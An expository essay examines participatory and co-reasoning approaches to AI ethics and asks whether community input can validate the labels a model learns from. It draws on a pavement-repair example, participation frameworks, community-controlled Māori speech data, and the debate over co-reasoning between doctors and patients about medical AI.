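# Participatory and co-reasoning approaches to AI ethics, and whether community input can validate a model's ground truth

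## How models are built and what they are taught to treat as true

Participatory approaches to AI ethics give people outside a development team a documented way to influence decisions about an AI system. Their influence can range from answering a questionnaire to holding a veto, and can cover any decision from which problem to work on to whether to switch the system off. Co-reasoning is a related practice in which ethicists, scientists, engineers and others work through a project's value-laden choices by exchanging reasons, early enough that the project can still change. Supporters of both expect fairer and more useful systems. Some also expect that a community's judgment can show whether the answers a system learned from were right.

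That further hope is hard to assess without knowing where the answers come from. A predictive model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. People choose the examples and decide what counts as the right answer to each one, usually early and out of public view.

### Choices at every stage

Developers describe a model's history as a lifecycle. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) lists planning and design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The phases often repeat and need not come in that order. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-step version for health care, in which a later step can also send a team back to an earlier one. Much of the work is technical,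 but every stage also involves choices that technical skill cannot settle, because they depend on what and whom people think important.

Suppose a city wants a model to rank its pavements (sidewalks) for repair. By asking for a repair queue, the city has already chosen one problem over others, such as finding which junctions cause falls or which streets a wheelchair cannot pass. Next it needs data, and has to decide whose experience to include. It has a database of ten years of residents' complaints that costs nothing to reuse, whereas a survey of every street would be expensive. Then someone has to label each street in the data, and decides that a street with a complaint in the past year counts as needing repair.

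During training, software adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. This requires a rule for weighing mistakes, so an engineer chooses a number for how bad it is to leave a broken pavement alone compared with sending a crew to a sound one. In choosing it, the engineer weighs broken hips against wasted wages. For evaluation, the team tests the model on streets it kept out of training, and must choose between one score for the whole city and a separate score for each district. At deployment, the city decides whether a high score puts a street straight into the repair queue or only serves as advice to a works engineer, who can overrule it. Oversight after release means deciding which failures are serious enough to change the model, and who may report them. The city can retire the system at any point, so it also needs some idea of how much harm it will tolerate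 before doing so.

The same choices arise in models that have nothing to do with pavements. Were and colleagues observe that health care still lacks a systematic way to make even the earliest of them, deciding whose needs a model should serve first.

### Construct, proxy, label and ground truth

The rule about complaints affects what the city's model will learn more than any other choice does. The city cares about danger to pedestrians, which is a *construct*, something the model should track but nobody can observe directly. The city uses complaints as a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. Each street's entry, "complaint" or "no complaint", is its *label*, and developers call the whole set of labels the *ground truth*. The term means only that a team has agreed to treat these answers as correct when it trains and tests the model.

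Proxies are common in applied AI. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the simple example of income standing in for socioeconomic status, and the more troubling one of COMPAS, a tool in the US justice system that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that might use past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the literature on algorithmic fairness come directly from mismatches between the construct a team wants to measure and what it measures instead.

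A numerical example shows why ordinary testing does not catch the mismatch. Suppose the city sets aside 1,000 street segments for its test, 500 in a district called Hillside and 500 in one called Riverside. In each district, 100 segments have dangerous pavement. Residents have complained about 80 of those segments in Hillside but only 20 in Riverside, where many people rent on short leases or gave up on the council long ago. Nobody complains about sound pavement.

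A model that reproduces the complaints perfectly will score 100 per cent but miss 100 of the 200 dangerous segments, including 80 in Riverside, and the city will treat those streets as safe. A model that finds all 200 will score only 90 per cent, because it disagrees with the labels on 100 segments. High accuracy on this test means that a model predicts complaints well. It provides no information about danger beyond what the complaints already held, since the test answers came from the same complaint line as the training data.

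Scoring each district separately would not help, because the first model scores 100 per cent in both. A larger database would not help either if Riverside residents kept complaining less. Fairness corrections can fail for the same reason. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which describes a model for classifying New York's municipal complaints, says that its own equity term divides by complaint volume and so inherits differences in who reports, unless someone corrects them first.

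### Complaints and conditions in real cities

The invented city is realistic. The City of San Diego's *Performance Audit of the City's Pothole Repair Operations* (2024) warned that repairs could be inequitable because crews work from public requests, though the auditors found equity complex to assess. According to *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), the main obstacle is that researchers rarely observe a problem unless somebody reports it. A street without complaints may have good pavement or residents who do not call, and finding out which requires a second source of information.

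Boston's public works department surveyed the condition of every sidewalk in the city in 2012 and again in 2015. In *Where the Sidewalk Ends*, de Benedictis-Kessner (2023) matched 24,527 segments across the two surveys with the repair requests residents made in between. Sidewalks in poorer neighbourhoods and in those with more minority residents improved more slowly. Where people in these neighbourhoods did request repairs, their sidewalks improved about as fast as those in whiter and wealthier areas, but fewer of them made requests. The analysis is descriptive and cannot prove that the requests caused the repairs. It still counts against the assumption that public input corrects unfairness by itself, because repair requests are a form of public input and unequal use of them was part of the problem.

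*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test in New York, which compared 9.6 million resident reports from 2021 to 2023 with about a million government inspections. The inspections covered street conditions, parks, rodents and two other kinds of problem, and the researchers excluded those that a complaint had probably triggered. Among neighbourhoods in equally bad condition, those with higher incomes, more graduates, more white residents and an older population reported more problems. Worse conditions also led to more reports, so reports do contain some information about actual conditions. But a model trained on both reports and inspections made predictions that correlated 5.3 times as strongly with the inspectors' ratings as those of a model trained on reports alone.

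Balachandar and colleagues treat the inspectors' ratings as unbiased and call them ground truth. That is a sensible working assumption for potholes and rats. But a rating, like a complaint, is a recorded proxy for actual conditions, though surely a better one. An inspector on foot can rate a slope as sound even though it tips a wheelchair.

### Who chooses, and who lives with the choice

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they chose the outcome for a model to predict. Textbook measurement starts with a concept and designs a way to measure it, but these data scientists mostly started with the data they had. They weighed validity, meaning whether an outcome captures the concept, against four other criteria: how well a model could predict it, how simple it was,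 whether it would carry over to other settings, and what it would cost. When an outcome failed on one criterion, they often replaced it with another outcome, and some dropped a project when they found no suitable one. Fifteen interviews in two fields cannot show how common this is, and Guerdan and colleagues stress that such improvising sometimes yields good solutions. The findings do explain why a competent team would settle for complaints, which are cheap, simple and already on file. They also mean that a team can choose an outcome partly because a model predicts it well, regardless of how well it captures the concept.

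Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Co-Producing AI* and found that most participatory projects consult people briefly or during a single phase, while experts keep control of problem definition, deployment and what happens afterwards. Participants in their four Montréal workshops wanted the people who live with the results to have more say in decisions. The twenty participants were researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, so their views are better evidence of professional opinion than of what residents want.

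Of the terms for people who might have a say in a model, *stakeholder* is the widest. The OECD applies it to every organisation and individual involved in an AI system or affected by it, directly or indirectly. In the pavement case, that includes the software vendor, the works department, the repair contractor, the mayor and everyone who walks. *Affected people* are those whose lives the outputs change, whether or not they use the system. A Riverside pensioner who breaks a wrist on a slab that the model ranked as safe is an affected person, and may never learn that the model exists. A *community* is a group of affected people who share a place, condition, language or identity, such as the tenants of one estate or the city's wheelchair users. Its members may disagree, for instance about whether to fix cracked slabs or missing ramps first. Because *stakeholder* is such a broad term, a city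 could hold a well-attended stakeholder workshop that includes nobody who walks in Riverside.

### Where participation came from

The idea that such people should have a say over technology is older than the models described above. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace it to Norway in the early 1970s, where computer professionals worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union. One of them, Kristen Nygaard, had helped create the programming language Simula and had then seen employers' analysts use it to redesign work, mostly to the employees' disadvantage. The union obtained public research money for its own project, which Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe as the first major research project in Norway that a trade union ran without the employers.

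Under the original, conventional plan, researchers would examine the planning systems at four companies, interview workers and write guidelines. In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, Nygaard recalls a growing unease that the project would end with some reports and two researchers who knew things on the members' behalf. The steering committee then voted to count the unions' actions, rather than the written report, as the project's result. Local members formed working groups of six to eight, studied the systems in their own plants, and at one company got a production control system modified. In 1975 the national union and employer federations signed an agreement that gave unions the right to be informed about new computer systems affecting their working conditions and to take part in developing them. The unions wanted to participate to gain bargaining power, and *Power to the People?*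 (2022) describes the wider Scandinavian aim as workplace democracy.

In Colombia the issue was land. The sociologist Orlando Fals-Borda left a university post in 1970 and joined a peasant movement on the Caribbean coast. Peasants there helped set the research agenda and interpret the findings, as Participatory Methods' *The participatory research of Orlando Fals Borda* recounts, and the work supported a campaign that included occupying large estates. The name "participatory action research" came only in 1981. *In search of the ontology of participation in Participatory Action Research* (Díaz-Arévalo, 2022) shows from Fals-Borda's papers that the name followed a period of self-criticism, in which he conceded that activist researchers had imposed their own preconceptions on the people they meant to serve. *Knowledge and People's Power* (Fals-Borda, 1985) gave the aim as "power" for the grass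 roots and not merely "growth". Valid data mattered as material for building that power.

Neither movement set out to make predictions more accurate. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that when North American designers adopted participation as a method, they left out the union, or any other body with independent authority to hold an institution to what it had heard from participants. Pandey and Saxena are critics who want the politics restored, but the change of purpose they describe is real. Many AI projects now invite people to participate in the hope of building a better model.

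That hope raises two questions. The first is whether participation improves models. If Riverside's residents help design the city's system, do crews reach more of the dangerous pavements, and are repairs spread more fairly across districts? The second is whether participation can validate a model's assumptions. If residents call a pavement dangerous but the inspector has graded it sound, their judgment might be good reason to change the label, or it might be another proxy with its own gaps.

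## What counts as participation, and how it is done at each stage

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) compiles an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, each of which had to meet two conditions. First, the project must develop, deploy or maintain a system that uses machine learning, or a similar statistical method, to automate, support or structure decisions. Second, it must have a documented mechanism through which affected people, community representatives or frontline workers can influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, the terms of deployment or oversight. Inviting Riverside's residents to a meeting about the city's pavement model does not by itself give them that influence.

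The second condition causes most of the difficulty. Mushkani wants the record to state which groups took part, at what stage, which decisions they could influence, and how their input became a decision. A web page saying that a team "listened to the community" supplies perhaps one of these. Requiring documents excludes some real influence, such as when a tenants' association changes a system through unrecorded phone calls to a friendly official. Still, outsiders have little other evidence for judging a claim of participation.

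Mushkani also separates participation in AI from AI that helps people participate in something else. Software that summarises a town meeting does not count as participation in AI unless people have a say in the software.

### Degrees of influence

The best-known scale of influence comes from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", about urban programmes in the United States. The ladder has eight rungs. Arnstein counts the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as no participation at all. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein calls tokenism. On the placation rung, citizens sit on a committee and give advice, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

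People who use the ladder sometimes disagree about which rung an arrangement belongs on. Mushkani and colleagues put public innovation labs and regular town hall meetings on the partnership rung, where citizens share authority over strategic decisions. That rung seems too high for a town hall meeting unless a charter says what the meeting can decide. Mushkani and colleagues do call for charters that set out roles, pay and audit rights.

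Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, drew on nine traditions, from Scandinavian workplace design to social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one ranking. Their scale has four modes:

- *Consult*: people express preferences, for example by ranking policies.
- *Include*: people discuss options that somebody else has defined.
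- *Collaborate*: people help to create the options.
- *Own*: people decide the outcome and also the procedure for reaching it.

They apply the scale separately to four questions: why participation is needed, what is on the table, who is involved, and what form the involvement takes. This improves on a single ladder because a project can score high on one question and low on another. For example, a city might let Riverside's tenants choose their own delegates but ask those delegates only about the map's colours.

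Delgado and colleagues do not assume that a higher rung is always better, although Arnstein's ladder suggests it is. The pavement case gives a reason for caution, because if Riverside's residents owned the whole model, they would also control repairs in Hillside.

Under a strict definition, consultation is not participation, because the people consulted have no power over the decision. The field often uses "participation" more loosely. Mushkani's atlas has six projects labelled public consultation, and Mushkani is openly unsure where consultation ends and participation begins. Of the 24 records marked as candidates for further review, nine are consultations or policy-level "participatory governance", where it is hard to tell whether anyone's input influenced a decision.

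### Hard cases

A paid annotator who labels 5,000 photographs of pavements from a fixed rulebook does not participate in Mushkani's sense, because she has no say in what "dangerous" means or in what the city does with the results. Her work still probably changes the model more than any public meeting does, and Delgado and colleagues note that many practitioners describe such "data labor" as a way of involving stakeholders. Annotators could count as participants if they were able to alter the rulebook. For example, the city might collect the photographs they could not classify and work with them to rewrite the instructions. The annotators would then influence a decision about the data, and Mushkani lists community annotation among the mechanisms that can qualify as participation.

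Mushkani does not count user testing "without decision influence" as participation. In most usability tests, a designer might watch someone try to file a report on a city's app, but she is free to ignore what she sees. If the city had promised in writing not to launch the app until wheelchair users could file a report unaided, the testers would have some power over deployment.

The easiest case is a person whose posts a company scraped from the web. She supplied data, probably without knowing it, and could not influence any choices. A right to opt out would let her decide whether her own posts are used, which would give her a little influence over the data but none over the model's purpose.

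A residents' council that may object but not veto does participate under Mushkani's definition, which requires only that input *can* shape the outcome. Arnstein would probably have called it placation. How much power the council has in practice depends on whether the agency must pause while it answers an objection, whether it must publish reasons, and whether any objection has ever changed anything. Press releases rarely include these details. If the council gets the same form letter each time, it doesn't serve the purpose of the definition, even though it fits the wording.

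The definition works worst for refusals. Suppose Riverside's residents reject the model before anyone builds it, and the city drops the plan. They have had more influence than any other group in these examples, but because no system exists, the case fails Mushkani's first condition and can't be included in the atlas. The research literature has the same gap. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed allowed participants to rule out AI as a solution, because the researchers had defined them as AI projects from the start. It seems better to count a refusal as participation whenever a documented procedure gave people the chance to refuse, because otherwise the evidence about participatory AI will come only from communities that accepted it.

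### What research projects usually do

Researchers presented all 80 of those projects as participatory in papers at computing conferences. Every project involved people in shaping the user interface, such as how the system should explain its outputs. Only eight allowed any input into the model itself, such as the features it uses, the objective it optimises or the score at which it triggers an action. Eight sought input on the system's scope and purpose. In 74 projects the leaders chose the participants. Sixty-eight gathered preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar exercises, and in 57 of those the researchers met participants only once. Three involved community members throughout.

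Delgado and colleagues also interviewed twelve of the researchers. Most had wanted to do more, but managers had fixed the targets, funding was short, or an academic post depended on publishing quickly. A researcher in social welfare pointed out that the system directly affected children, who could not legally make decisions. Another admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought that was better than nothing.

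Delgado and colleagues reject that defence as a general rule because a short exercise can use people's time for someone else's purposes, strengthen whoever already dominates the group, or take the place of a process that would give participants more influence. They want each team to specify in advance how much authority participants will have, so that the two-hour session at least doesn't mislead them about it.

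Teams short of time often replace affected people with proxies that are easier to reach. For example, teachers have spoken for children, and design researchers have relayed messages between participants and engineers. One interviewee on the algorithmic side recalled hardly getting to talk to the participants. Other teams train a model on people's stated preferences and let it vote for them, as in WeBuildAI, a project with a food-donation service. One interviewee who was designing a system to allocate resources saw a weakness in this approach, because many participants had very different priorities by the end of the questioning than at the start. A model fitted to their early answers would keep voting according to priorities they no longer held.

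### Before anyone commissions a system

A system is easiest to change before it is built. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) gives public agencies a procedure for deciding whether to build a tool at all. To show why they need one, it cites Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud detector for more than two years before finding out that the detector had falsely flagged over 90 per cent of its cases. Kawakami and colleagues developed the procedure between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates.

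The procedure starts with a proposal, which may be a leader's idea or a tool another agency already uses. The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses among four topics and invites people suited to each. The topics come with 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on societal and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the organisation will run and monitor the tool. Because 52 questions are too many for one afternoon, the guidebook recommends a shorter set, 19 for goals, and participants can swap in others. Many of the questions are blunt, such as what evidence there is that the problem exists and what new problems would arise if the tool worked perfectly.

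During the workshop, the facilitator writes down answers and disagreements. If the group cannot settle a question, it agrees on what to find out and returns to it later. The resulting report contains a recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks, and the main counter-arguments with the agency's reply to each. An early version of the process required everyone to agree before the project could move on, but Kawakami and colleagues dropped this requirement after participants found it impractical. Finally, the agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, opens an online forum for anonymous comments, and says what it will do about the concerns people raise.

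A developer described the kind of project such a workshop might stop. Agency leaders wanted a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected any. The developer's team tried to talk them out of it because the model would have raised many false alarms and every alarm meant an intrusive investigation, but the team had no formal occasion to make that argument.

The guidebook is weakest in how it involves the public. It lists community members as possible guests at the workshop on societal and legal matters, but Kawakami and colleagues say they designed the current version for conversations among agency staff. Most residents would first see the proposal in the published report, which would already include a recommendation. A community advocate in the study said that often "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". Kawakami and colleagues have not yet tested whether agencies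 that use the guidebook make better decisions, though the agencies in the study planned pilots.

*Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes a fuller set of documents for a deliberation about an AI system. The organisers write terms of reference stating the deliberation's authority and limits, a stakeholder map giving the reason for including each stakeholder, and a note naming the facilitator and explaining the choice. The participants then produce agreed definitions and a log of arguments, judgements and counter-judgements. These documents would let an outsider check whether Mushkani's second condition was met, and the log would show whether anyone answered the residents' objection.

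### Control of data and licences

Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of Delgado and colleagues' "own" mode. It has archived its broadcasts since 1990 and now builds speech technology from them.

The station keeps control of its recordings by storing them on its own platform, which about 20 Māori radio stations now use. It built the platform because the large global ones require users to sign over certain rights in what they upload, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that people who contribute recordings consent to their use and keep ownership of them. A "kaitiakitanga" (guardianship) licence bars anyone from using the resulting tools for discrimination or surveillance. The licence also covers every partnership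 with an outside organisation, according to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Such a licence lets a community influence how its recordings are used long after they are made, because it applies even to people the community never meets.

This control extends to labelling. Leoni, Steven and colleagues, who are members of the station's staff, describe the process in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (2024). Their system transcribes spoken Māori, so its labels are transcripts. Language specialists transcribe each recording, review it and confirm that it is suitable before it can enter the training or test data. They remove offensive material and hold back knowledge that is not for general release. If the system is meant to transcribe all kinds of speakers, they balance the recordings by age, gender, tribe and fluency.

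When the engineers have a new model, they calculate its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong. The specialists read the transcripts separately, because the rate can improve while the language in them gets worse. Then both groups meet and decide what to fix.

One such meeting led the team to hold back a model with a better score. The team had wanted to fix a fault in which text disappeared whenever a second person began to speak. The specialists assembled an hour of radio news with frequent changes of speaker, the engineers added similar training examples, and the error rate fell. But the specialists noticed that the new model no longer handled a feature of the local dialect that earlier models had handled. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling does not change. The new model turned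 *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua*.

The model had also begun to confuse two short words, *ko* and *kua*. The team considered this tolerable because either word left the sentence grammatical. They considered the dialect fault disqualifying, because the station is accountable to the five tribes of the Far North and the model no longer represented how their people speak. The engineers suspected that the cause was 930 hours of recently added English audio, in which an "h" sound is nearly always spelled "h". They balanced it with about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic audio that switches between languages. The model then represented the dialect again, its error rate fell further, and the team released it.

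This is the station's own account, and it does not say how speakers outside the station regard the result. The case also fits poorly with the usual definition of participation as involving people "outside the development team", because when a community owns the developer, there may be hardly any such people left to include. Here, two or three specialists on staff had the power to block a release, and nine of the eleven people on the project are Indigenous.

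### Labelling guidelines that a community writes

Few communities own an AI developer, but they can exert more modest control by writing the instructions that annotators follow. *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis (Mushkani, 2026), describes such an effort in Montréal. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped to build a dataset for training an image-generating model to depict inclusive public space.

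The organisations' members supplied 634 concepts in their own terms, which the project merged into six criteria. Annotators then compared pairs of images on these criteria and could stay neutral. They made 37,710 comparisons covering 13,462 images, which the project used to adjust the model. In a later workshop, residents compared the adjusted model with the original. They preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no preference 1,100 times.

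How the 634 concepts were merged into six criteria deserves more attention than the size of the dataset, because whoever does the merging decides which distinctions annotators can still express. If "I can sit down here" and "nobody moves me on" are both merged into "comfort", no number of comparisons will separate them.

The pavement city could use the same method. One engineer wrote its current rule about complaints in a minute. Riverside's residents would instead start with their own cases, such as a lip that stops a wheelchair's front wheels or a slope that is fine until it freezes. They would group the cases under a few criteria, test the criteria on a hundred photographs, and rewrite the instructions wherever two careful annotators disagreed. This would produce a page or two of guidance and a set of worked examples, which inspectors or paid annotators could apply to the whole city. The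 residents would have participated even if they never labelled another street.

### Audits, registers and complaints

Once a system is running, the people it affects can examine it for harm in "crowd audits". *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of the guides that companies and researchers publish for ethical AI work, discusses these audits but found that none of the toolkits it studied had adopted them. One of the toolkits, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, does give community groups resources for questioning a system and campaigning about it.

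An audit of this kind needs access to outputs more than to code. In the pavement city, residents would take the list of streets that the model rates as safe, walk them, and photograph what they find. They would then have a file of cases where the model's rating doesn't match the street's condition. This evidence would be especially useful because it would not come from the complaint line, which is the source of the city's training and test data. Whether the audit counts as participation depends on what the city does with the cases. Residents have influence if the city has agreed to review every case and publish its response. Without that agreement, they could still have influence by taking their findings to the local newspaper, but the city would not have granted it.

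Registers are meant to help people find out which systems exist, because they can't audit a system they have never heard of. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish structured descriptions of the algorithms they use, with a channel for feedback. The United Kingdom has a standard form on which public bodies record a system's purpose, data, oversight and likely impact. Mushkani treats the city registers and the UK form as precedents for the atlas, where each project's page has separate channels for disputing a fact, adding a comment and asking for sensitive details to be removed. Comments are kept separate from corrections, so an editor cannot remove a criticism by revising the entry.

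A city's AI register gives people information and a way to send feedback, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to act. A feedback form without a duty to reply ranks low on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. To move it higher, the city would have to say who reads the messages, how soon they must answer, and what kinds of complaint require a review of the model.

### A plan for the whole lifecycle

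Each of these methods applies to one or two stages. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani and colleagues propose joining such methods into a single five-phase lifecycle in which citizens, subject experts and technologists make decisions together in every phase.

| Phase | What people do together | What should come out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-framing | Define the problem, ask who is affected, look at how similar systems failed | An agreed problem statement, a first list of risks, a participation plan |
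| Co-design | Choose data sources, types of model and ideas for the interface; compare who gains and loses under each | Technical specifications and a readable record of the choices |
| Co-implementation | Gather data and train the model, while citizens review data summaries and error reports | A model with a traceable history of decisions |
| Co-deployment | Test the system with citizen representatives and experts before wider use | A charter that assigns responsibility for harm, and a way to contest outputs |
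| Co-maintenance | Audit the system regularly as conditions and norms change | Recommendations to update, suspend or retire it |

The plan has good practical detail. Its guiding questions for deployment cover how long a model should count as valid and what should trigger its withdrawal, and those for maintenance include who pays for the audits. One workshop participant said that monthly meetings would continue only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

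The plan is less clear about how much power communities have. Mushkani and colleagues say they built in community veto rights, but in the last phase citizen assemblies and committees may only "recommend" that a system be suspended or shut down. They acknowledge that they did not examine how a veto would fit with an organisation's lines of accountability. No one has yet run the whole lifecycle on a real project, so its costs and benefits are unknown.

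None of the five phase descriptions mentions labelling. Citizens would presumably discuss labels while choosing data or reviewing errors, but a busy team could easily skip a topic that the descriptions leave out.

### Where participation happens

Mushkani's atlas records the stages at which people took part in each of its 131 projects. A project can be counted under several stages, so the shares of projects at each stage add up to far more than 100 per cent.

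| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Mushkani warns that the table's figures describe the collection and do not estimate how common anything is in the world, so we can't conclude that 65 per cent of all participatory AI projects involve people in defining the problem. The atlas started from 95 projects in an earlier academic review. Mushkani then added cases, partly to broaden its coverage of governance mechanisms such as public registers, which must have raised the count for governance. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and half the records come from North America and Europe. Projects that publicise their work are also easier to find than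 those that keep their records private. The stages are one curator's reading of public documents. Mushkani grades the evidence as A for 98 records and C for 25, and treats only 70 of the 131 as core cases.

The review by Delgado and colleagues is a useful comparison because its sample has different faults. It found much less participation in the early stages. Only 8 of its 80 research projects involved people to shape a system's scope and purpose, while 85 of the 131 projects in Mushkani's atlas had participation in problem formulation. Much of that difference probably comes from selection. Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented route to a decision and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. Delgado and colleagues took papers in which academics and companies called their own work participatory, and many of those projects had settled the purpose before inviting anyone.

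The two sources agree that participation is rare when the model is being built. Eight of the 80 research projects allowed any input into the model, and in the atlas the shares are 12 per cent for training and 7 per cent for model development. The two collections have such different biases that they are unlikely to share this gap by accident. Missing documents may explain some of it, since teams write reports about workshops but seldom about decisions such as the choice of a threshold.

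The gap matters to anyone who hopes to influence labels, but it is easy to misread. Influencing labels during training is usually too late, because teams settle them earlier, when they choose an outcome to predict and write the rule for recording it. The atlas has no separate count for that work. Some of it may fall under problem formulation, where participation is most common. But residents can agree in a workshop that the city should find dangerous pavements, and an engineer can later decide without them that a pavement counts as dangerous if somebody has complained about it.

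The Situate AI Guidebook shows how this can happen even in a careful process. It places the choice of outcome under goals, a topic for a mixed group, and the meaning of the recorded data under data and modelling, where Kawakami and colleagues suggest inviting only AI practitioners. One sample question for that session is whether "reunification" in child welfare records has always meant reunification with the parent. Families who have been through the system might know the answer better than those practitioners.

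Participation at the evaluation stage, which 57 projects in the atlas have, is a limited second chance if the team gives participants only a score. Riverside's residents could not tell from the pavement model's perfect score that it misses most of their dangerous streets. They would need to see the labels, be allowed to dispute them, and have a budget for changing them. Te Hiku's specialists had roughly this kind of access and authority. They had checked the transcripts before training, they read the model's output as well as its score, and their objection could stop a release.

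## Reasoning together early in a project

When Te Hiku's language specialists and engineers met to decide what to fix in a model, each group had to give reasons that the other could question. This is an example of co-reasoning. In a survey, by contrast, people form their opinions separately and don't have to respond to anyone else's.

Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, develop the idea for hospitals that use software to recommend diagnoses or treatments. Laws and guidelines often require a "human in the loop", meaning someone who can overrule the software, but don't make clear what that person should do. Salloch and Eriksen argue that the doctor should work out what a recommendation means together with the patient.

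### Patients as fellow workers

The argument starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together begin with different standpoints and no guarantee of agreement. None of them may settle the matter by force, so each must offer claims that the others can follow and contest, and must accept valid claims in return. O'Neill calls people who reason this way "fellow workers", a term she takes from Kant.

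Treating patients as fellow workers demands more than the usual ideal of shared decision-making, in which a doctor explains the options and the patient states informed preferences. A fellow worker can also say that something is false. Suppose a program rates a woman as unlikely to benefit from surgery. She might express a preference, such as staying out of hospital. But if she says the program is counting an illness she never had, she has given the doctor a reason to distrust the rating.

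Salloch and Eriksen hope that such exchanges will reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgment was better. Researchers have tried telling doctors about the bias and making them more accountable, with little success. Letting doctors experience a system's failures helps somewhat, but mainly with the kind of recommendation that failed. These exchanges differ because a patient can ask why the doctor agrees with the machine, and the doctor then needs a justification that doesn't come from the machine.

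In support, Salloch and Eriksen cite research in which people reason more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know what kind. This seems to conflict with the poor results of making doctors more accountable. A patient's questions may work better because they come during the decision and are hard to predict, but Salloch and Eriksen offer no trial of this.

Salloch and Eriksen make a stronger case that patients have relevant knowledge. Some programs predict whether a patient will misuse opioids, and a doctor who trusts the score over the patient may refuse pain relief to someone who needs it. Patients can also correct mistaken beliefs about them. One clinician who tested a decision aid doubted that patients could understand "uncertainty". Salloch and Eriksen point out that this is a factual claim, which the clinician could have checked by talking to patients.

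### Integrating principles

Guidelines for medical AI usually list principles, such as autonomy, justice and explainability, and advise readers to balance them when they conflict. O'Neill objects that no metric exists for such a trade-off. She proposes *integration* instead, in which people interpret each principle in light of the others and look for a course of action that respects them all. She compares this to solving equations, which often requires several constraints.

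Salloch and Eriksen apply integration to the supposed conflict between accuracy and explainability. Research with two citizens' juries suggested that patients care less about explanations than professionals assume, especially when accuracy is at stake. Salloch and Eriksen reply that this treats explanation as a fixed thing, a causal account of how the model reached its diagnosis. A patient may be satisfied to learn that the system finds patterns in data, that experts first classified the data, and that designers weighted some features to avoid missed cases. A doctor can tell her this without making the model less accurate.

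This removes some conflicts, but it can also hide a conflict by lowering the standard. A patient whom the system has misjudged needs to know what went wrong in her case, and a general description of how the system finds patterns won't tell her. O'Neill's comparison also suggests that some conflicts can't be resolved, since a set of equations with too many constraints may have no solution. Salloch and Eriksen accept that some conflicts survive, for instance when doctors and managers think that a reliable but opaque system is worth what patients lose by it. They want institutions to deliberate about these cases with patient groups, health workers and administrators.

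### What patients and doctors can question

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published at least 17 commentaries on the article in September 2024, according to the list on PhilArchive. Holm and Ploug open theirs, *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, by observing that most of us accept that a car mechanic knows more about engines than we do. A customer can ask the mechanic to explain the bill, but has few ways to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds correct. Salloch and Eriksen say that patients without medical expertise can contribute by asking questions. Those questions may well expose a doctor who has no reason for following the machine, but they are less likely to expose one whose reason is bad but plausible.

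Doctors may also know little about the software. Kostick-Quenet and Ayaz's commentary is about the limitations of co-reasoning between patients and doctors, and Salloch and Eriksen concede two of them. The software's interface may not show doctors enough to justify a recommendation, and patients may not be able to get usable information about the software's data, biases and performance.

*Addressing ethical issues in healthcare artificial intelligence using a lifecycle-informed process* (Collins, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, 2024) describes a severe example of this problem. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient's condition will worsen. Many never fully tested it on their own patients, partly because the company kept the algorithm secret. Since whole hospitals struggled to examine the model, a doctor and patient at the bedside had little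 chance of doing so.

Ranisch asks in a title whether the human in the loop might be a "scapegoat", someone who takes the blame for a machine's mistake. Salloch and Eriksen try to protect patients from this by separating two kinds of responsibility. Patients would be answerable, meaning others may ask for their reasons, but not liable if the decision turned out badly. This still leaves doctors exposed to blame, because they remain liable for decisions that rest partly on software nobody in the room can inspect.

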